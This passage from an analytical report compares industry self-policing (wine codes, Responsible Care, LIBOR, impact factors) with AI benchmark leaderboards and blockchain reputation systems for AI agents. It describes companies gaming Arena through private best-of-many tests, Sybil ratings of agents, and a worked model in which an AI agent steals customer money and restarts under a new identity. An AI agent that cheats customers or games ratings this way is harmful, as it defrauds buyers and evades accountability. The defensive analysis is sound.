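The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, in a similar way. Companies review each other's submissions, and auditors can also examine a few in detail, including some picked at random. Random audits alone would be a weak deterrent. If a submission had a 2 per cent chance of being audited, the penalty would have to be at least fifty times the gain from cheating to deter it. Audits are more useful combined with peer review, because competitors can point auditors to results that look too good.

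Leaderboards that rank AI models have mostly had weaker rules. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the operator for letting a small group of companies, above all Meta, Google and Amazon, privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. One company had tested 27 versions. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points.

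The study began with a complaint by a rated company. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, the researchers say their own open model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than commercial models. They asked the operator about this in November 2024 and learned of the private tests from the replies. As at SPEC, a competitor had the motive and knowledge to look closely. But it had no right to demand anyone's files, and the study did not come out until the following year.

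In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and it estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The two figures differ mainly because they are based on different spreads in the versions' scores. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of 65. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of 5. With 3,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 6. Arena's figure of 11 points is therefore realistic for equally good versions,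 while a gain of 100 points would require versions that voters actually like to very different degrees.

Arena argues that in the latter case the leaderboard helps companies find their best model, which is what a benchmark should do. This is a fair answer if the goal is to measure voters' preferences, but readers often take the score as a sign of accuracy or usefulness. A company that tries 27 versions may simply find the one with the most flattering tone, and more votes won't correct for that.

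Further votes do remove luck, and Arena's rules now make more use of them. In its first reply, Arena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. Under the later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until there are enough new votes. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that users tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until the model can be retested. Companies may still test several versions in private.

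SPEC doesn't prevent private attempts either, since a company can run the benchmark as many times as it likes in its own laboratory before submitting a result. This matters less at SPEC because the measurements are precise. The xFusion server needed 150, 151 and 150 seconds for its three runs of xalancbmk, and only the median counts, so a company would gain little by picking its best attempt. Arena reports margins of error of 20 points or more for some scores, and with margins that wide, choosing the best of several attempts brings a real advantage. The noisier a metric is, the more it needs a rule requiring either disclosure of every attempt or a fresh measurement of the winner.

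Many other AI benchmarks use fixed questions and suffer from contamination, which happens when the questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it is supposed to work out. This resembles a compiler built with prior knowledge of SPEC's code, except that it often happens by accident, because companies train their models on large parts of the internet. Arena's users keep asking new questions, which reduces the problem, but Arena also shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112 per cent. Arena replied that this experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions on which a language model judges the answers, and that the figure therefore does not apply to its live leaderboard.

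SPEC's test B would be hard to apply to such cases. A compiler maker can switch an optimisation off, run a program ten times and compare the results, but to measure the effect of a leaked question directly, an AI company would have to retrain the model without it.

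## Field record: wine makers, chemical firms, banks and journals

Computer makers can check a rival's SPEC result by rerunning the test. Most other industries have no check this easy, and their attempts at self-policing have had mixed results. In two of the four cases here, the members share a reputation. These are Hungarian wineries that sell under a place name and American chemical companies after the Bhopal disaster. In the other two, the members share a published number. Banks used their own estimates to set LIBOR, an interest rate, and the impact factor ranks academic journals by how often articles cite them.

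| Case | Who could cheat | Who could see it | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian wineries | A winery that sells weaker wine under the shared name | Other winemakers, who check the wine before sale | Loss of the name, in one region for up to five years | Several schemes lasted, at least one faded |
| Chemical companies | A member that ignores the codes it signed | Hardly anyone, since members monitored themselves | None in the first decade | Members polluted as before, but accidents did less harm to other companies |
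| LIBOR | Any bank on the panel | Everyone saw the estimates, but few could test them | A threat of expulsion | Regulators took over and later ended the rate |
| Impact factor | Editors, alone or in groups | Clarivate, which holds the citation data | No impact factor for a year | New suppressions most years, with no clear sign that gaming has declined |

### Winemakers who taste each other's wine

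Like Washington's apple growers, the wineries of a region share a reputation that any of them can exploit. Megyesi and Mike (2016), in *Organising collective reputation*, therefore treat the region's name as a common-pool resource. They studied two groups of Hungarian wineries that had set up quality controls, and concluded that the conditions Ostrom found to help groups govern pastures and fisheries also help them govern a reputation.

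One of the groups was in Csopak, a village near Lake Balaton with about 250 hectares of vineyards. *A kollektív cselekvés vállalkozói* ("Entrepreneurs of collective action"; Kucsera and Mike, 2020) follows its later history. Every grower there must belong to an official association, which can propose legal standards for wines that carry the village's name. But most members either sold no wine or did not aim at quality-conscious buyers, so the ambitious winemakers saw no chance of strict standards. In 2011 eight or nine of them wrote their own rules, the Csopak Codex, following the model of a group in Austria's Wachau region.

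The codex allows only Olaszrizling grapes from first-class sites. Each year the participating growers form a committee that follows the wine through production, checks it at four points and announces which wines may use the name. The growers first applied the rules in 2013, and nearly all the medium-sized quality wineries took part.

Much of this matches Ostrom's list. A map of vineyards sets the boundaries, the growers make their own rules and monitor each other, and the local council recognised the arrangement by helping them register the name as a trademark. The trademark may matter most, because it makes exclusion easy. A winery that fails a check can still sell its wine, but not as Csopak Codex, so the new name is less of a commons than the old one.

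In the larger region of Szekszárd, wineries share a bottle embossed with the town's coat of arms. The participating winemakers taste each wine blind before it may go into the bottle. A laboratory keeps a sample and, if a customer complains, can check whether the bottle holds the wine the tasters approved. A winery that breaks the rules can lose the right to the bottle for five years. Within a year or two, production reached about 300,000 bottles.

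In Eger, which has about two and a half times Szekszárd's vineyard area, a committee picks the best of each year's wines under the shared name Egri Csillag. Tasters try that wine again the next year before they judge the new ones, to keep their standards steady. The written rules, however, allow almost any grape and very different styles, and some producers complained that the wines had only their name in common.

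Four winemakers in Badacsony began working together in 2012, inspired by Csopak, but the attempt largely failed. By 2019 little was left except a fairly inactive social media page. The main wineries lie far apart and make different kinds of wine. Many also sell to tourists who don't look for quality, so they would have gained little from a better reputation.

Kucsera and Mike mainly show that the successful rules lasted and won support. This does not prove that the wine improved or that buyers learned more from the label. Gal and Jambor (2020) provide some further evidence from prices in *Geographical Indications as Factors of Market Value*, which analysed 2,672 wines in Hungarian shops and supermarkets. Groups whose members sold similar amounts of wine tended to set stricter standards, and stricter standards went with higher prices. But the study covers official place names, not private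 schemes like the codex. Prices were also related to how hard it was for newcomers to enter, so some of the premium may reflect limited competition.

### Chemical firms that improved their reputation first

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies realised that an accident at any one company could now bring new laws, boycotts and higher insurance premiums for all of them. Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and soon made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on safety, health and the environment. The first code covered outreach to people living near chemical plants, and companies held thousands of plant tours.

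The programme had almost no means of enforcement. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that members monitored themselves for the first decade and that the association expelled nobody. Fines might have caused antitrust problems, and a company could escape any penalty by leaving.

In a study published in 2000, Lenox and Andrew King compared the toxic emissions of members and other companies. Dirtier companies were generally more likely to join, though a few large, cleaner ones had also done so. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and there was weak evidence that they were slower. Lenox suggests that some companies joined for legal protection, since following an industry code can help a company show in court that it was not negligent.

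Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), nevertheless found that the industry benefited. They measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Each accident had injured or killed someone. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards almost nothing. Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4 per cent.

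Both findings can be true because King and Lenox measured what companies released into the environment, while share prices depend on what investors expect regulators, customers and insurers to do. Lobbying, advertising and open days can make a harsh reaction less likely even if emissions stay the same. The programme may also have improved how companies handled emergencies, which the emissions data would not show.

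After 1989, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry. But when an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares fell no less than non-members'. If investors had taken membership as a sign of safety, members' shares should have fallen less. Barnett and King think openness is the likelier explanation for the benefit, because people who already know a plant's risks learn less from an accident there. Share prices can't show, however, whether the public had become better informed or only calmer, which is a crucial difference for a welfare proxy.

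The estimates are also less solid than the 30,751 observations behind them suggest. Only 4 per cent of the observations date from before Bhopal, and only 17 per cent from the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no support for this. However, companies began reporting their toxic emissions to the government's Toxics Release Inventory in 1987, which could also have made single accidents less alarming.

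Members paid for the programme but gained no extra protection, so each had a reason to leave the work to others. Lenox reports that the companies that stayed out were mostly small or made few chemicals, and that enough of the others kept participating even though each would have gained by dropping out.

After the critical study, the association brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining members that fell short, according to King's own account, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Later research found members more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has an interest in this story, as he says his research helped bring about the change. Even so, the industry's reputation had recovered without enforcement, and enforcement came only after outsiders had published evidence that members were not improving.

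### Banks that estimated their own interest rate

At its height, LIBOR determined payments on contracts worth more than $300 trillion, including company loans and mortgages. Every working day, the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, asked a panel of large banks what interest rate they could borrow at from other banks. For most of the 2000s, the dollar panel had sixteen banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the remaining eight, which was supposed to stop any one bank from distorting the result.

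Suppose the sixteen honest answers are 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.16 per cent. The middle eight run from 3.05 to 3.12 and average 3.085. The bank whose honest answer is 3.12 would profit from a lower rate, so it answers 2.95. The calculation drops 2.95 as one of the four lowest answers, but 3.04 then moves up into the middle eight, and the average falls to 3.075. On contracts worth $10 billion, a difference of 0.01 percentage points over three months comes to $250,000.

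Trimming does limit the damage. An answer of 2.00 would have had exactly the same effect as 2.95, whereas in a plain average of all sixteen it would have lowered the rate by 0.07 points. It works much less well against a group:

| Banks that answer 2.00 | Published rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.085 |
| The one at 3.12 | 3.075 |
| The four from 3.09 to 3.12 | 3.045 |
| The five from 3.08 to 3.12 | 2.91 |

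With five liars, the calculation can discard only four of the false answers, and the fifth enters the average at full strength.

Banks lied for two reasons. Traders with bets on LIBOR asked colleagues at their own bank and friends at other banks to nudge their answers up or down. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their answers to protect their reputations. The association published each bank's answer along with the rate, and a high answer suggested that other lenders thought the bank was in trouble, so honest banks looked weaker than dishonest ones.

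The banks' answers were published, but they were hard to check because banks had largely stopped lending to each other for longer periods, which left few real loans to compare them with. The *Wall Street Journal* reported doubts about the rate in the spring of 2008. The association threatened to exclude banks that gave false answers, and it carried out a review, but it expelled nobody and left the method largely unchanged. The committee that oversaw the rate drew most of its members from the banks themselves.

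Regulators in Britain and the United States fined Barclays about £290 million in June 2012, and other banks later paid far more. The evidence came largely from traders' emails and chat messages, which competitors could not have demanded to see. Britain made submitting LIBOR rates a regulated activity in 2013 and made manipulation a specific crime, and a new administrator replaced the trade association in 2014. Each bank's submission now stayed secret for three months to give the bank less reason to use it to look healthy, and this secrecy probably made the submissions more honest.

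These reforms couldn't bring back the missing loans. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that in one combination of currency and loan period, about a dozen banks had made only fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016. Most versions of LIBOR ended in 2021, and the main dollar rates in June 2023. The US replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is the median rate on actual overnight loans backed by government bonds, weighted by loan size. These loans usually total more than $1 trillion a day, so anyone trying to shift the median would have to make enormous loans at bad rates. SOFR is harder to manipulate partly because it measures something different from LIBOR. Its loans have safe collateral, so it reflects little of the risk of lending to banks, which LIBOR was partly meant to capture.

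The criminal cases showed that when a rule requires an honest estimate, it can be hard to say what counts as a false one, even with the traders' messages in evidence. London juries convicted Tom Hayes in 2015 over LIBOR and Carlo Palombo in 2019 over its euro counterpart, but the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025. The trial judges had in effect told the juries that, as a matter of law, an answer influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that whether an answer was genuine was a question of fact for the jury. It did not declare the traders innocent, and said there had been ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes. Prosecutors decided against a retrial.

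Banks have policed each other successfully under other conditions. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* describes the New York Clearing House Association, whose members risked a general panic if one bank failed. The association could inspect, punish and exclude members, and it used their transactions to measure what each one contributed and consumed. Yue and Ingram also credit the close-knit community of bankers, who could easily watch each other. LIBOR traders knew each other well too, but they used their contacts to arrange false answers. A reckless bank in New York endangered its fellow members, while a bank that skewed its LIBOR answer took money mostly from whoever held the other side of its contracts. Some of its competitors stood to gain as well.

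### Journals under an outside referee

A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to what it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles it published in those years. A journal with 100 articles and 200 citations scores 2.0. One more review by a friendly author, citing all 100 articles, would raise the score to 3.0.

Something like this happened in 2010, as the publishing consultant Phil Davis showed in a 2012 blog post. A review in *Medical Science Monitor* cited 490 articles, 445 of them from another journal, *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 dated from 2008 or 2009, the two years that counted toward that journal's 2010 impact factor. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. Later in 2012, the publisher of the impact factor withheld both journals' scores.

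That publisher, now Clarivate, owns the metric, holds the full citation record and can search it for unusual patterns, so this is not a case of journals governing themselves. It suppresses the impact factor of journals with extreme self-citation and of those that take part in "citation stacking", where journals boost one another through citations. The suppression normally lasts a year, and Clarivate may also review the journal's place in its database.

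According to Retraction Watch, a news site on scientific misconduct, the impact factor's publisher left 66 journals without one in 2013. Clarivate suppressed the impact factors of 33 journals in 2020, 10 in 2021, a handful in each of the next two years, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. The list contains about 22,000 journals, so fewer than one in a thousand lost its impact factor in 2025. If one journal in fifty games its score, which is only a guess, Clarivate catches about 4.5 per cent of them in a year. To deter gaming at that rate, losing the impact factor would have to hurt a journal about 22 times as much as gaming helps it.

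Clarivate also makes mistakes. In 2020 it suppressed the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, which publishes a large share of all descriptions of new animal species, then restored it after taxonomists protested. Taxonomists can hardly avoid citing *Zootaxa*, even when they publish in it. Heavy self-citation is normal in a small field with one dominant journal, so Clarivate can't tell, even from complete data, which citations an author added for good reasons.

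The evidence that suppression deters gaming is weak. The number of suppressions does not reliably measure gaming, because it also depends on how strict Clarivate is and how well editors hide what they do. Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, surveyed thousands of researchers in economics, business and related fields. About one in five said an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's journal without naming any gap in the article. Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, looked for journals whose self-citations fell suspiciously often on the two years that count toward the impact factor. The share of such journals was stable from the 1980s to the early 2000s and then rose strongly. The impact factor's publisher was by then suppressing dozens of journals in some years, though the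 share might have risen even faster without this penalty.

Some journals may have moved to a form of gaming that is harder to detect. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) found three Romanian physics journals with low or moderate self-citation rates that together supplied more than half of the citations in each other's impact factors. Besides punishing journals, Clarivate has since changed the impact factor formula. From 2025 it excludes citations to or from retracted articles, which removes some of the benefit of fake papers without anyone having to prove who was to blame.

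### Which differences matter

Winemakers could check quality more directly than anyone else in these cases. They could taste a rival's wine before it reached a customer, and open another bottle if they disagreed. Bankers had no such test for an estimate of a loan that nobody had made. Clarivate has excellent data on citations, but citations are the metric itself, and the quality of the research is much harder to observe. A heating company's customer benefit score is closer to the impact factor than to wine, unless the marketplace also records later breakdowns.

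Credible penalties help, but these cases do not show that they are enough. Neither Responsible Care nor LIBOR penalised anyone at first, and neither made its members behave better. But Clarivate penalises journals nearly every year, and gaming continues. There are thousands of journals, so an editor who games the metric has a good chance of escaping notice, while a Csopak winemaker who cheats has to get past a committee of neighbours four times.

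It also matters whether members suffer when the shared resource loses its value. Csopak's winemakers sell wine under the codex name to customers who can choose another wine. The chemical companies needed to reduce public fear of them, and did so before they could show any reduction in pollution. The LIBOR banks could profit from a false rate as long as others trusted it, and most borrowers had no other rate to choose.

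These cases are a poor guide to how often self-policing succeeds, because none was chosen at random. Kucsera and Mike chose places where they already knew winemakers had organised themselves. *Communities after markets* (Mike and Megyesi, 2018) describes such self-governance as rare in post-communist Europe, so the wineries are exceptions. Suppose 100 groups try to protect a shared name and 10 succeed. Researchers who find all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures will calculate a success rate of 67 per cent instead of 10.

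LIBOR entered the record for the opposite reason. Its failure was so expensive that regulators spent years collecting messages that would otherwise have stayed private. They would not have investigated a panel of banks in the same way if it had answered honestly or lied more carefully. Because failed groups are missing from the record, it is also harder to learn from the successes. Badacsony's winemakers had a model to copy and the will to try, and if most failed groups did too, these features can't explain why Csopak succeeded.

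## Field record: reputation scores in AI agent markets

Anyone can inspect every rating given on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single party can rewrite, whereas failed attempts at self-policing elsewhere often leave no record. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for keeping AI agents' identities and ratings on such ledgers, so that agents from different organisations could choose each other without prior dealings. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reported more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October.

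ERC-8004 has three parts. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. De Rossi and colleagues wanted the level of protection to match the stakes, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. But by mid-May 2026 nobody had put the validation registry into operation on these blockchains, so readers had only the ratings.

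A rating consists of a number and two optional labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The registry has no official score and instead averages the ratings from whichever reviewers and labels a reader selects. It bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating that agent, but an owner can open another wallet (an account on the blockchain) and use it to submit a rating. The standard includes a warning about false reviewers and relies on outside services to filter them. This is close to Hardin's pasture without rules, since anyone can add a rating and nobody is responsible for removing false ones.

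### What the ratings contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, comprising 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. Most agents were little more than placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

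The ratings were hard to compare. Some reviewers gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label, and 730 entries on Base recorded revenues. The registry also accepts almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to 0–100 would prevent this, but one extra rating of 100 would still lift the typical agent's average above 90, because most agents have only a few ratings.

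A rating costs the reviewer only the blockchain's transaction fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The typical Base agent with traceable income had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a false rating there. Few reviewers offered evidence that they had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

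To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first funds each reviewer's wallet received. A new wallet must receive funds before it can pay any fees. If several reviewers' first funds came from the same wallet, directly or through other wallets, the researchers flagged them all as Sybil identities, even if they were active on different blockchains. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, because these can serve many unrelated users.

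| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of reviewers appeared to be automated. On BNB Smart Chain, a single wallet funded 20 reviewers who gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents. These made up about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73 per cent of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost about $2.

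Because the flagging rule ignores money from smart contracts, it can miss groups like the one on Base. It can also flag unrelated reviewers, for instance if an exchange sent them their first funds from the same ordinary wallet. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers raised the average score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Low ratings may be attacks on rivals, but they may also come from a service that tests many agents automatically.

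The study cannot show how informative the scores ever were, so it is unclear whether gaming used up their credibility or they never had any. Xiong and colleagues had no independent measure of the agents' quality, so they could not calculate how much of the variation in quality the scores explained. They also had no earlier period of honest rating for comparison, because their data begin with the launch.

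Agents rated on two blockchains provide limited evidence about whether reputation scores track quality. If each score explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality and their errors were unrelated, their correlation would be about 0.6. The actual correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. But reviewers on different blockchains rate different things, and nearly all of the agents in the first group scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers were honest.

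It is also unclear who decided to cheat. A simple script can send ten ratings from each of 80 wallets, so the pattern on Base is not evidence that an AI agent came up with the scheme. The owners may have planned everything. Xiong and colleagues also do not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

### The price of a new identity

Sanctions would not help much if offenders could start again under a new identity. In the earlier example, where gaming gains an agent 1.9 units and inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine must be 9.5 units to deter gaming. But if a new identity costs 2 units, an agent that is caught will switch identities and leave the fine unpaid. Its expected loss from gaming is then only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, less than the 1.9 it gains. Raising the fine to 95 would change nothing, because an agent that is caught would still lose only the 2 units.

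Registering an agent in Zhang and colleagues' system would cost roughly 3 to 13 cents on Ethereum at the transaction prices they use. An established agent that registers again under a new identity therefore mainly loses its record and the customers that the record attracts. Because Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes identities transferable, a cheat may also be able to buy an agent that already has good ratings.

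*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the loss of a good record is enough to keep an agent honest. This example uses the paper's formulas for a market where reputations change very slowly, with its standard values scaled up to dollars. An agent handles $100 of customers' money a week and keeps $6 as its fee. It could instead steal $70, but it would then need a new identity, which costs $5 and attracts only $1 of business a week. The agent values income one week from now at 90 per cent of income today.

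If it stays honest, its future fees are worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = $60. If it cheats, it gets $70, pays $5 and can expect fees worth another 54 cents under its new name, a total of $65.54. Cheating is therefore the better choice, even though the new identity never regains the old one's business. The result depends on how much business the agent has:

| Weekly business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and starting again |
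|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12.00 | $9.54 |
| $45 | $27.00 | $27.04 |
| $100 | $60.00 | $65.54 |

A better reputation can thus make cheating more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. More patience reverses this. If the agent had $100 of weekly business and valued next week's income at 95 per cent of today's, honesty would be worth $120 and cheating only about $66.

Making new identities more expensive would also work. At $10.54 or more, the impatient agent with $100 of business would stay honest. But honest newcomers would pay this too, and on Base it is 15 times what the typical paid agent had earned. Buyers can also make new identities less useful to cheats by distrusting newcomers, unlike the reputation system in Agent Bazaar, which gave every new seller a score of 0.8. This too puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because of what earlier cheats did.

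If agents must pay a deposit, one that cheats and then abandons its identity still loses money. Suppose the agent has to deposit $10, a tenth of its weekly business, and tying up this money costs it 30 cents a week. Honesty is then worth $57 and cheating about $55.50. But Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits make each order less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into quality.

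Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. This is easy if the agent steals, but much harder if it only times its questionnaires well. ERC-8004 does not require deposits. In the standard's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, *ERC-8004*, one participant argued that a built-in deposit scheme would suit too few of the ways people use agents.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer proposal, would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains to one main identity. Penalties would stay with that identity even if the agent dropped the registration it had cheated under. An owner could presumably still escape them by creating a new main identity and not linking the old registrations to it.

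### Ratings drawn from payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend several repairs but have not tested them. One is to use the median rating instead of the average, so that a single extreme rating has little effect. On Base, however, flagged reviewers gave more than 90% of the ratings, so the median would usually be one of theirs. Another is to require proof that the reviewer paid the agent, but a dishonest agent can pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

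*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses records from x402, a system through which software pays for online services, instead of ratings. To deal with self-payment, it counts only payments that connect to the buyer's own purchases.

Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service and is considering a map service it has never used. One other customer has paid $8 to each service, and another has paid $1 to each. Trust flows from the buyer to the translation service, then to its other customers, and from them to the map service, and each payment limits how much can pass. In the strictest version, the map service gets a rating of 4, because the buyer's payment limits the total to 4. In the version that worked best in tests, the buyer's payment counts once for each of the two customers, and the rating is 8.

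A fake map service can have false customers pay it any amount, because the money stays with the cheat. But to connect with this buyer, the false customers must also pay the translation service, and the cheat does not get that money back. A rating of 8 therefore costs the cheat at least $8, however many identities it uses. The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the services the buyer already uses.

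Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. They looked at 813 buyers who later paid a service they had not used before. The best version ranked that service first for 22.8 per cent of these buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers. A simple count of customers who share a service with the buyer did just as well, at 23.2 per cent, but was far cheaper to manipulate:

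| Aim of the attack | Cost with the simple count | Cost with Anduin | Anduin cost as a share of the target buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |
| Top five for all 813 buyers | $138 | $1,661 | 4% |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 | 1.3% |
| First place for the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |

The 20 per cent figure is therefore the most favourable one. A cheat that targets only the largest buyer breaks even by capturing 2.3 per cent of that buyer's spending over the previous three months. The real cost may be even lower, because the cheat receives genuine services for its money and might use or resell them.

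In Ostrom's terms, Anduin provides a boundary and some monitoring, but no sanctions. Each buyer has its own boundary, which includes only customers who have paid a service that the buyer also uses. The payment records provide the monitoring at no extra cost. Without sanctions, a cheat risks only the money it spends on the attack. New services have no rating until a connected customer tries them, and new buyers see no ratings.

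Payments also show what buyers chose, not whether they were satisfied. A customer who paid once and received nonsense still counts in the service's favour, and about half of all buyer-service pairs had only one payment. In the heating market, a rating based on payments would be hard to game, but it would be a poor proxy for welfare because it would show which companies get orders from similar customers, not whose boilers keep working.

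### Limits on trust in strangers

AgentValve, a system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much cheats can take at one time. Each agent extends trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. To pay an unfamiliar seller, a buyer needs a chain of these trust links to the seller with enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the trust and creates a direct link from the buyer to the seller, while a bad report destroys the trust all along the chain.

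If honest agents' links to a group of cheats total $20, the honest agents have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment, even if its ten thousand members vouch for each other without limit. Zhang and colleagues added as many as 10,000 false identities to a network built from real Ethereum transactions, and this maximum did not change. The amount at risk grew ten-thousandfold under a rule that simply counted good reports.

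New sellers enter through a few founding agents that everyone trusts. A seller that wants $5 of trust pays a nonrefundable $5 fee. The fee addresses the problem of cheap identities because a new identity costs as much as the damage it can do at first.

AgentValve comes closer to Ostrom's principles than Anduin does. The entry fee and the founding agents set a boundary, buyers do the monitoring, and the loss of trust is a sanction that grows with the payment. A blockchain program enforces all this, but someone still has to choose the founding agents and decide how much trust they may give out.

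However, the limit caps losses at any one moment, not over time. A cheat that behaves well for a while earns more trust and can then take more. If a buyer does not report a failure before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the cheat can exploit it again. If a repaired boiler breaks down a month later, for example, the deadline may well have passed.

Dishonest buyers can also abuse the sanction by giving bad reports on good work, which destroys trust between honest agents. When chains have at most six links, these buyers can destroy up to $5 of trust for every dollar they pay to honest agents. The attack is costly, but a seller that wants to cut off a rival may still find it worthwhile.

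AgentValve would currently shut out many honest agents too. In the network built from real transactions, which had 1,055 members, only 13 to 50 per cent of sample payments went through, depending on the limits on how many chains a payment could use and how long they could be. For 44 per cent of the payments, the network contained too little trust whatever the limits. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger and denser artificial networks with generous limits, so the problem may shrink as the market grows. Cost is another obstacle, since approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum and the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

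### Holding the owner liable

A more conventional solution is to make every agent's owner register under a verified legal name and pay for the damage the agent does. Gatta and colleagues point out that ordinary platforms can ask for business credentials and verified means of payment, so misconduct there may lead to exclusion or legal liability as well as a bad rating. A registered owner gains little by abandoning an agent. In the example with $100 of weekly business, cheating was worth $5.54 more than honesty. An 8 per cent chance of having to repay the $70 would remove that advantage.

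Liability also makes it less important whether the owner or the agent decided to cheat, because an owner who pays either way has a reason to supervise an agent that might discover a trick on its own. A register of owners would also help against Sybil identities, because a marketplace could count all of one owner's wallets as a single reviewer. The 80 wallets on Base would then have shared one vote on each agent they rated, or had none if their operator also owned those agents.

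In Ostrom's terms, liability provides a boundary and makes sanctions harder to escape, but someone still has to do the monitoring. Ramji and colleagues note that credentials certify who a party is but not how good its service is. A court would also need evidence that an agent had gamed its score, and gaming could be as hard to prove as dishonesty was in the LIBOR trials.

Courts are also too expensive for disputes over a few cents. A marketplace would probably have to do most of the enforcement by excluding all of an owner's agents at once, and leave only large losses to the courts. An owner could still get a new identity by forming a shell company, which costs more than a few cents but may cost little compared with what a successful agent can steal. The identity requirement would also shut out developers who cannot or do not want to prove who they are, including some who were drawn to ERC-8004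 because it lets anyone register without permission.
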